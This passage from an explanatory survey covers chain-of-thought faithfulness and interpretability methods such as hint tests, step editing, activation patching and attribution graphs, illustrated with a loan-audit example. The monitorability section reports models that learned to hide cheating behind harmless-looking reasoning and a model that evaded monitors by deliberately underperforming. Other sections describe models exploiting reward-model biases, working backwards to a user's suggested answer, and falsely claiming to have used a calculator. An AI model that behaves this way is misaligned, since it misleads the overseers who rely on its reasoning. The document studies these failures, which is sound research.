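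### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A model might write, "The professor thinks it's C. Working through the chemistry, I also get C." This mentions the hint but presents the answer as the model's own work. The marking scheme determines whether it counts as an admission of using the hint.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, marked the same 10,276 runs in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Sending the runs without a match to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, gave the 69.7% above. The differences between the last two methods were very uneven:

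| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tags on the question give C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found C | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |

In 883 runs with the professor hint, the phrase search and panel found an admission but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reverse happened in 2 runs. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

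The choice of method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. No human readers labelled the runs, so there is no independent way to tell which method was more accurate. A developer that wanted its model to look faithful could choose the method that ranked it higher, just as a lender can choose between attribution methods.

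### Editing a step and letting the model continue

Planted hints can expose omissions, but they don't show whether the written steps affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

In one of their examples, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more. The model writes the step "Total = 5 + 3 = 8", which is then changed to "Total = 5 + 7 = 12". If the model goes on to answer 12, the written step has affected the answer. If it answers 8, it got that number from somewhere else, probably the question, which is still in its input. The question and the original step contain the same information, so changing only the step may have no effect, as with the applicant who sent both payslips and bank statements.

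Jia and Mu measured how often a wrong answer followed the edit for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without edits was 86.5% on the school maths, 74.8% on the exam questions and 57.9% on the hard reasoning. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps matter more when a task is harder for the model. The DeepSeek model, whose training had emphasised reasoning, followed the edits much less often than Gemma and didn't show the same steady rise across the tasks.

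The three sets of questions also received different kinds of edit. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations in school maths, but in the other two sets they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of edit, they inserted false claims into the school maths as well, which produced wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases. They then changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic, which produced wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. The difference between easy and hard tasks therefore doesn't come mainly from the kind of edit. The kind of edit can still matter a lot, since false claims in the same hard arithmetic produced wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. Even among exam questions with an identical format, Gemma's rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7%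 in a subject called global facts.

The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people read a random sample of the continuations and put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The automatic scoring had marked as wrong some correct answers that were words or option letters. The readers found rates of 15% for the exam questions and zero for school maths, so the order of the three was unchanged.

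The test also left out every question that the model had originally got wrong. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out what this kind of filter does to a score. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The filtered score differs from the score for all questions by

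Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when A and C tend to be 1 together, and P(C = 1) is the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. Its answer responds to the edit on 60 of the 100, including 50 of the 75. The score is 60% for all questions and about 67% after the filter. The formula gives the same gap, because (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.75) ÷ 0.75 is about 0.07.

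On arithmetic problems, Pan and Pan found a gap of 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and positive gaps for the other three models they tested. Jia and Mu's filter may have had a different effect, since their models followed edits more often on harder tasks. The filter removed a larger share of the hard questions than the easy ones, so the rates describe only the questions each model could already solve.

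If editing a written step doesn't change the model's answer, that doesn't prove the original step misdescribed what the model did. The network that Bai and colleagues examined still calculated its running sums after training had removed the written steps. Gemma may likewise have added 5 and 3 internally and described this accurately, even though changing the description had no effect on its answer. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation.

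### Whether the model ignored the edit or corrected it

When someone inserts a false step into a model's written reasoning and the model still reaches the right answer, it may have corrected the step or ignored it. A model that corrects the step has evidently used the written reasoning, and an auditor can see where it did so. But if the model ignores the step, the text may have no bearing on its decision.

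Jia and Mu had a language model sort the recoveries, and the result depended heavily on its instructions. They tried four versions of the instructions on the same 15,336 recoveries. The model labelled 4.0% of them as ignoring the edit under one version and 89.2% under another.

Many recoveries contain no comment on the error. In one logic problem, the edited step wrongly states that "not(True)" is True. The model's next line treats it as False and reaches the right answer without comment. The instructions that Jia and Mu used for their main results counted a silent return to the right value as an "implicit correction". A stricter version required some sign that the model had noticed the error. The text isn't enough to tell whether the model registered the false claim and rejected it or never took it into account.

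Two people who sorted 500 continuations usually agreed with the stricter version. They matched the main labels on 96.2% of cases when the only question was whether a wrong answer had followed the edit. When they also had to separate ignoring from correcting, agreement fell to 76.0%, mostly because they saw no correction where the judge had reported one. The self-correction rate of 36.3% in the main results for Gemma on exam questions is therefore probably too high. The rates in the table above don't depend on the distinction between ignoring and correcting.

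### Replacing the internal values behind a step

A model may follow an edited reasoning step merely because it appears in the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text unchanged and altered the network's internal values at the point where the model had written the step. This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace values from one run with values from another and check whether the output changes.

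Their puzzles used made-up names, so the model couldn't rely on facts it had memorised. A simple puzzle of this type might contain these facts:

- The mentor of Dax is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Pell.
- The rival of Sorvin is Tamo.

The question is who the rival of Dax's mentor is. The model writes "Grunkum" as step 1, "Pell" as step 2, and answers "Pell". The test then works as follows:

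1. Change the first fact so that Dax's mentor is Sorvin, and run the model again.
2. Save the internal values from one layer of the network at the place where the model writes "Sorvin".
3. Return to the original puzzle and substitute those values at the place where the model writes "Grunkum".
4. Let the model finish, and check whether it answers "Tamo".

Random damage to the network could also change the answer, but it would rarely produce the one name that follows from Sorvin. Checking for that name is therefore a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes.

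For Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, the answer changed to the predicted name in 76.9% of cases. Putting the same values at a random position did this in only 11.3% of cases, and patching after the model had answered never did. So in these puzzles, the answer depended on most of the written steps. The effect was strong in the early and middle layers and had disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the model had already read the step by then.

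Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the text of the same steps, and the answer changed to match the edit in 88.2% of cases. In a direct comparison, 111 steps passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often the answer depends on a step, especially on the easiest puzzles, where the gap between the two tests was about 20 percentage points.

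Part of the gap may come from the patching. Patching replaces values in one layer and leaves the written name unchanged, so some trace of "Grunkum" remains. When the researchers patched the original fact in the puzzle, which the model had to use, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, so a step could matter and still fail the test. The true rate for these puzzles probably lies between the two results.

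The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse. Its rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step puzzles, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Text editing gave rates 9 to 19 points higher for the small model, so it would have understated this weakness.

Jia and Mu found that steps matter more on harder tasks, but here, longer puzzles didn't change how much one Qwen model's steps mattered and made the other's matter less. The tasks are very different, though, and the small model solved only 120 of its 250 puzzles in the required format, so the comparison rests on a selected group. Both studies used small models, and the puzzles only required looking up invented names. Neither study gives a rate that an auditor could apply to a large commercial model reading loan files. The auditor would have to run the tests on the lender's own system, and patching requires white-box access.

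### What an unmentioned influence proves

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning given, it must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They don't require a record of every internal operation. For example, a loan model's chain of thought could omit how the model adds two numbers, but not the postcode if that decided the case.

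Their explanation for the failures is that a transformer can pursue several routes to an answer in parallel, while written reasoning presents one sequence of steps. The model may retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, calculate the square root of 144 and match the problem to a similar one all at once, then write down only the calculation. If another route can supply the answer, deleting the written calculation may not change it. Models also correct errors without noting the correction. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 two lines later.

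Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of the papers relied on the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 out of 35. These figures describe research papers, so they don't show how often hospitals or lenders make the same assumption.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that critics rely too much on planted hints. Any short account of a large computation must leave things out, so a chain of thought can omit a hint and still describe part of what happened. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. In their own hint tests on three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then used other methods to test whether leaving out the hint's influence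 made the reasoning useless.

In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer in up to 60% of the cases that had failed the hint test, so the reasoning had affected the answer in those cases. Rates were much lower for some other models and hints.

They also had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. If n attempts follow the hint and c of them mention it, that chance is

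1 − (number of ways to choose k attempts from the n − c that don't mention it) ÷ (number of ways to choose k from all n)

With the professor hint, the chance that the small model Gemma-3-4B mentioned the hint at least once rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take such increases as a sign that the models' accounts were incomplete. But this chance rises quickly even when mentions are rare. If only 10 of 100 attempts mention the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 84%. An applicant receives one decision with one account of it, so the rate for a single attempt matters more to her. For hints in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chances of mentioning the hint.

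Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the written reasoning. They compared the probability of the hinted answer in three situations. The percentages here are invented to show the calculation:

| Question | Reasoning supplied | Probability of hinted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without hint | Written without hint | 10% |
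| With hint | Written without hint | 30% |
| Without hint | Written under the hint's influence | 45% |

In this example, the direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. The effect through the reasoning is 45 − 10 = 35 points, because the reasoning makes the model more likely to give the hinted answer even when the hint is gone. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear effect through the reasoning for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

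This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer and wasn't just added afterwards to justify it. But reasoning that affects the answer can still mislead. Suppose an applicant's postcode makes a lender's model more likely to discount her overtime pay. The model writes that the overtime "may not continue", leaves it out of her income, and refuses the loan because of the lower figure. If an auditor edits the income, the decision changes, and every written step passes the test. The applicant still cannot learn that the model would have counted the overtime of someone with the same payslips in another district.

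The reply's data also has a weakness. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed most of the real ones. These errors probably don't overturn their case, because they repeated the dots test, among others, on cases where none of the hint's words appeared and reached the same conclusions.

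Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, provide evidence for both positions. They compared the internal concepts that five models used when answering directly with those they used after writing out their reasoning. Removing the concepts common to both often made the answer much less probable, so the written reasoning was connected to concepts that affected the answer. But some of the concepts that drove the answer never appeared in the text.

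Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that it can be useful once other methods have confirmed it. Much of their disagreement is about what to call an account that leaves out a decisive influence. An incomplete account can be as unhelpful as a false one to an applicant who has been refused, but a developer looking for a faulty step can learn a lot from incomplete reasoning if the answer depends on the steps it includes.

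Barez and colleagues address the objection that they hold models to a higher standard than people, who also give reasons that aren't their real ones. They answer that in critical fields, others can check an expert's account against documents and credentials. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers can inspect a network's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

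### Reasoning that is informative enough to monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a task or relied on a hint. The monitor is usually another language model. Reasoning can leave out a great deal and still be monitorable, as long as it contains enough clues for the monitor to make the prediction.

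OpenAI built 13 evaluations. Some change the model's situation and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and check whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. A third group checks whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

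In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

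Follow-up questions also helped. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" The reasoning it wrote before replying was more informative to the monitor than the reply. This matches the gap Young found between reasoning and replies, and suggests that an auditor should ask to see both.

Monitorability was very low, however, on one task that tested whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. The evaluations also cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to test. In the lender's case, a monitor looking for cheating might overlook a postcode effect, because favouring certain districts involves no attempt to deceive and the model's written reasoning may contain nothing suspicious.

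Training can also reduce monitorability. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave models higher rewards if a monitor approved of their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't grade the reasoning, seemed safer. OpenAI found no meaningful decline in monitorability during two large training runs, but warned that larger runs might cause one.

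Later models have been harder to monitor. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, Astra sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI still includes chains of thought in its internal monitoring of Astra, along with the rest of the model's activity. This is a sensible use of imperfect evidence, but the 2025 results no longer reliably show how much such monitoring catches.

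A model can also leave out simpler things than its motives, so a loan decision could lose a premise without any hidden shortcut. If the model can't open the tenancy agreement, it might assume a typical rent, complete the subtraction and refuse the loan without mentioning that it never read the agreement. The decision would depend on the subtraction, and the arithmetic would be correct, but the applicant's actual rent would no longer affect the result. An auditor who compared the written rent with the tenancy agreement would catch the error, unless the assumed figure happened to be right.

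## Tracing the computation inside the network

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could patch a reasoning step because they knew from their puzzles which name to expect there. An auditor of a loan model may not know what to expect. The model might calculate the money left over, use the postcode, or do something nobody has thought of, and a test designed for one can miss the others. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for finding the steps without guessing them first. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token the model writes.

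*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the method works and tests how far it can be trusted.

### Building the graph

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the units' outputs using "features". A feature is an artificial unit that is inactive most of the time and often responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. Training penalised both poor imitation and having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time. Its imitation still had an error of 21.7%.

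For each prompt, the researchers fill this gap with error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns. With these additions, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Nobody can interpret an error node, and the graph doesn't show what produced it.

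Next, the researchers calculate the links between features:

strength of a link = activity of the first feature × its weight on the second

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, the link has a strength of 2 (these numbers are invented). The links into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows how much each source contributed.

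Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program keeps only the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group features with similar roles by hand.

The result is a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress one group of features in Haiku itself and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They chose the labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

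### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku could have done the same, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together activated "say Austin". The shorter route consisted of direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin".

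Tests on Haiku supported the chain. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital left the "Texas" features largely unchanged, but Haiku no longer answered with a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and added the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

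The prompt still contained "Dallas" during the swap, so the intermediate step was strong enough to override the direct link. This is good evidence that Haiku used the step, but it doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. The researchers suppressed features by pushing them below zero, which is a stronger change than removing them. If they had only removed "Texas", the direct link might still have produced "Austin".

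A network can therefore use a chain and a shortcut together, so finding one doesn't rule out the other. A loan model might subtract rent from income and also have a direct link from postcode to approval. Both would give the same decision for most applicants. If an auditor changed the model's internal value for the money left after rent and the decision changed, she could correctly conclude that the model used that value. But the postcode link could still decide cases where the value was close to the threshold.

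Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes to the output for almost every prompt they studied, and even a weak route can be decisive. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from ordinary recipe features that training had linked directly to chocolate. Features representing the scoring system's biases contributed much less, but suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

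### How much each symptom contributes

Attribution graphs can also give a rough idea of how much weight a model puts on each premise. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea and slightly abnormal liver tests. When they asked which other symptom to ask about, Haiku chose visual disturbances. The graph showed that the details of the case activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. Pregnancy contributed by far the most to these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct problems it had also represented.

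A doctor could judge whether these contributions were reasonable, but the graph alone doesn't show this because it contains no intended weights to compare them with.

In another case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and slightly swollen ankles, and Haiku proposed asking about chest pain. That is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply. The man's breathlessness and swollen ankles fed into the "heart failure" features as expected. The features for acute coronary syndrome also led to the question, but they received only weak input from any of his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Haiku was comparing the two diagnoses. It may instead have learned the shortcut of asking about chest pain whenever a patient might have a heart problem.

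### Adding without carrying

To add 36 and 59 on paper, we add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add the tens. Haiku got the right answer, 95, by two parallel routes:

- One route recognised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
- The other estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92".

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which is what you would get by keeping the estimated size and adding 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but Haiku answered 91, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

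When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to add and to explain addition by separate processes, and that it learns to explain by imitating explanations people have written.

Both numbers affected Haiku's answer, so no premise was lost, but its explanation included a carrying step it had skipped. A false explanation like this could matter to a loan applicant even if the decision was correct. If the explanation listed subtracting her rent as a step, but the model had actually matched her file to rough categories of income and rent, correcting a small error in the rent might have no effect, and she couldn't tell why from the explanation.

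### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The graph suggests that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the user's suggested answer of 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or for "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. They repeated this with a problem Haiku could solve, which required the square root of 64, and it reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

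Tests on the written reasoning alone could easily miss this, as with the applicant's discounted overtime. If an auditor changed 0.8 to 0.6 and Haiku then answered 3, the auditor would conclude that the answer depends on that step.

In a third version, with no suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and its answer seemed to be a guess. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out a calculation that their method missed.

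### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that a chain, a shortcut or a false explanation can occur in Haiku, but not how often. In the cosine example, the researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor might not have.

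The graphs describe the replacement model, which can work differently from Haiku. Without error nodes, the replacement for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes inside replacement and original models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A chain that spans many layers must therefore be tested on the original model.

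Copying the attention patterns also means that the graph can't show why the model read from one place and not another. Haiku correctly chose option B when asked which of three years marked the end of the Second World War. The graph traced this answer to the option labelled B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

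These gaps matter most when an auditor is looking for a dropped premise. If rent doesn't appear in the graph of a loan decision, the model may have ignored it, but there are several other possibilities:

- The effect of rent may be hidden in an error node.
- Rent may have changed where the model directed its attention.
- The pruning may have removed a weak link that was still enough to decide a close case.
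- A low rent may have switched off a feature that would otherwise have led to a refusal. The graphs normally show only active features.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that, in a safety audit, their method could very well miss the computation that matters. An audit that found no problem would therefore be only weak evidence that there was none.

### When other components compensate

If suppressing a feature changes the answer, that is good evidence that the feature mattered. The feature may still have mattered if the answer stays the same, because other parts of the network may have compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls this self-repair, documents it in language models, and uses a small formula to show why it can mislead researchers.

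Applied to the lender, let u be the applicant's rent and x an internal copy of it, so that normally x = u. A later component adds its own output f to the copy, and the rest of the network receives

y = x + f

A researcher disables the copy by setting x to 0. There are two simple ways in which this could leave y unchanged:

- **Erasure.** The later component always cancels the copy, so f = −x and y is always 0.
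- **Self-repair.** The later component does nothing while the copy is intact, but supplies the rent itself if the copy is wrong. So f is 0 when x = u, and otherwise f = u.

| Case | Rent | y with the copy intact | y with the copy disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | £700 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | £900 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | £700 | 700 | 700 |
| Self-repair | £900 | 900 | 900 |

Disabling the copy has no effect in any row, even though the rest of the network never receives the rent with erasure and always receives it with self-repair. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by changing the rent itself, which changes y only with self-repair. An attribution graph of a normal run wouldn't show the backup, because the backup is inactive until something goes wrong.

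McGrath and colleagues say these two formulas are surprisingly good models of what they saw in real language models. More recent work also suggests that important information seldom depends on one component. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts by several routes, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons (the network's own units). An auditor who disables a few neurons and sees no change therefore has little reason to think they were irrelevant.

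### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a test that works perfectly may not pick out a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check a very large number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned the "exclusive or" of two bits. There are several ways to calculate this, such as checking that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

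Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed. They found 85 that made no errors. Each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations for one tiny network. They then started from two algorithms and searched the network for units whose values behaved like the algorithm's steps when they changed those values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

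The median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Keeping only the simplest explanations didn't reliably narrow them to one.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, and that the problem might not carry over. In their experiments, networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so this result gives some hope that the problem is smaller for them. But the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

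Every correct explanation of "exclusive or" must use both bits, so the explanations disagree about intermediate steps, not premises. Explanations of a loan model could disagree about the premises too. Suppose the model contains one route that uses money left over and another that uses postcode, and each gives the right decision on all the old files. A researcher who searched for a circuit using only those files could find either route and conclude that it explained the model. If the lender traced two versions of its model and got different graphs, the difference might come from the choice between equally good explanations and not from the retraining.

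One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do and lets engineers control it. That may be enough for a developer who wants to fix a fault. It is less satisfactory for an applicant who wants to know whether the lender refused her because of her rent, since two explanations could give her different answers.

### Newer tools and a change of priorities

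Researchers outside Anthropic can now use attribution graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several groups have rebuilt the method, and a free software library supports a few small open models with up to about 4 billion parameters.

Shone and Dunlap question whether researchers need to replace the model's own neurons with trained features. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. If this holds more widely, researchers could trace a model's own neurons and avoid the doubts about a replacement model. They would still have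 to deal with facts spread over many neurons.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads a model's internal values without drawing a full graph. The lens identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given point, and it can reveal reasoning that never appears in the output. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that found the intermediate values used in a model's reasoning more reliably, though this result is preliminary. A lender could use such a lens to look for "money left over" or the name of a district while its model processes a file. As with a probe, finding the concept wouldn't prove that the decision depended on it.

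Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down.

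Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools for examining the network's internals are therefore more necessary, though still incomplete. The change of priorities suggests that neither team expects full explanations soon, but it doesn't prove that they are impossible.

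### Whether any method can certify that a premise was used

Whether the auditor needs to look inside the model depends on what has to be certified. If it is only that rent affected one applicant's decision, a removal test can be enough.

Internal tracing becomes useful when the auditor has to certify how the rent affected the decision. Suppose she finds features that represent money left over, replaces their values with those from another applicant's file, and gets the decision that the new amount implies. She then has good evidence that the model used that step in this case, as Lindsey and colleagues had for Texas. She still can't certify that the model gave the rent its intended weight or that no shortcut contributed.

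No current method can certify that a large language model uses a premise properly for every applicant, or that it never uses a forbidden one. Each attribution graph covers one prompt, and the best results came from prompts much simpler than a loan file. A trained person usually needed one or two hours to understand a graph, not counting follow-up tests. At that rate, 10,000 applications would take at least 10,000 hours, and most of the graphs might not provide a useful explanation. A lender could more realistically trace a few disputed refusals and use removal tests for the rest.

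## Cases found in deployed and near-deployed systems

Researchers found the best-documented cases of lost premises in real systems using simpler methods than tracing a network. In some cases, the model learned a shortcut in the data. In others, the model learned the target it was given, but that target differed from what people wanted to know. Better training methods won't correct a poor target, because choosing the target is a design decision.

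### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a sound model would count it as a reason to admit someone. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how the project's models instead weighted asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

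The problem came partly from the choice of target. Hospitals needed to know which patients would die without admission, but their records showed which patients had died after whatever care they received.

The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers also trained a program that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors worked out the probable cause. Accuracy on held-out patients couldn't have revealed the error, because those patients had received the same kind of care.

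The researchers had the data, models and doctors they needed to correct the networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like the small loan formula. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could simply change that weight.

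On one dataset, using logistic regression instead of the neural network meant giving up a good deal of accuracy, with an AUC of 0.77 rather than 0.86. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

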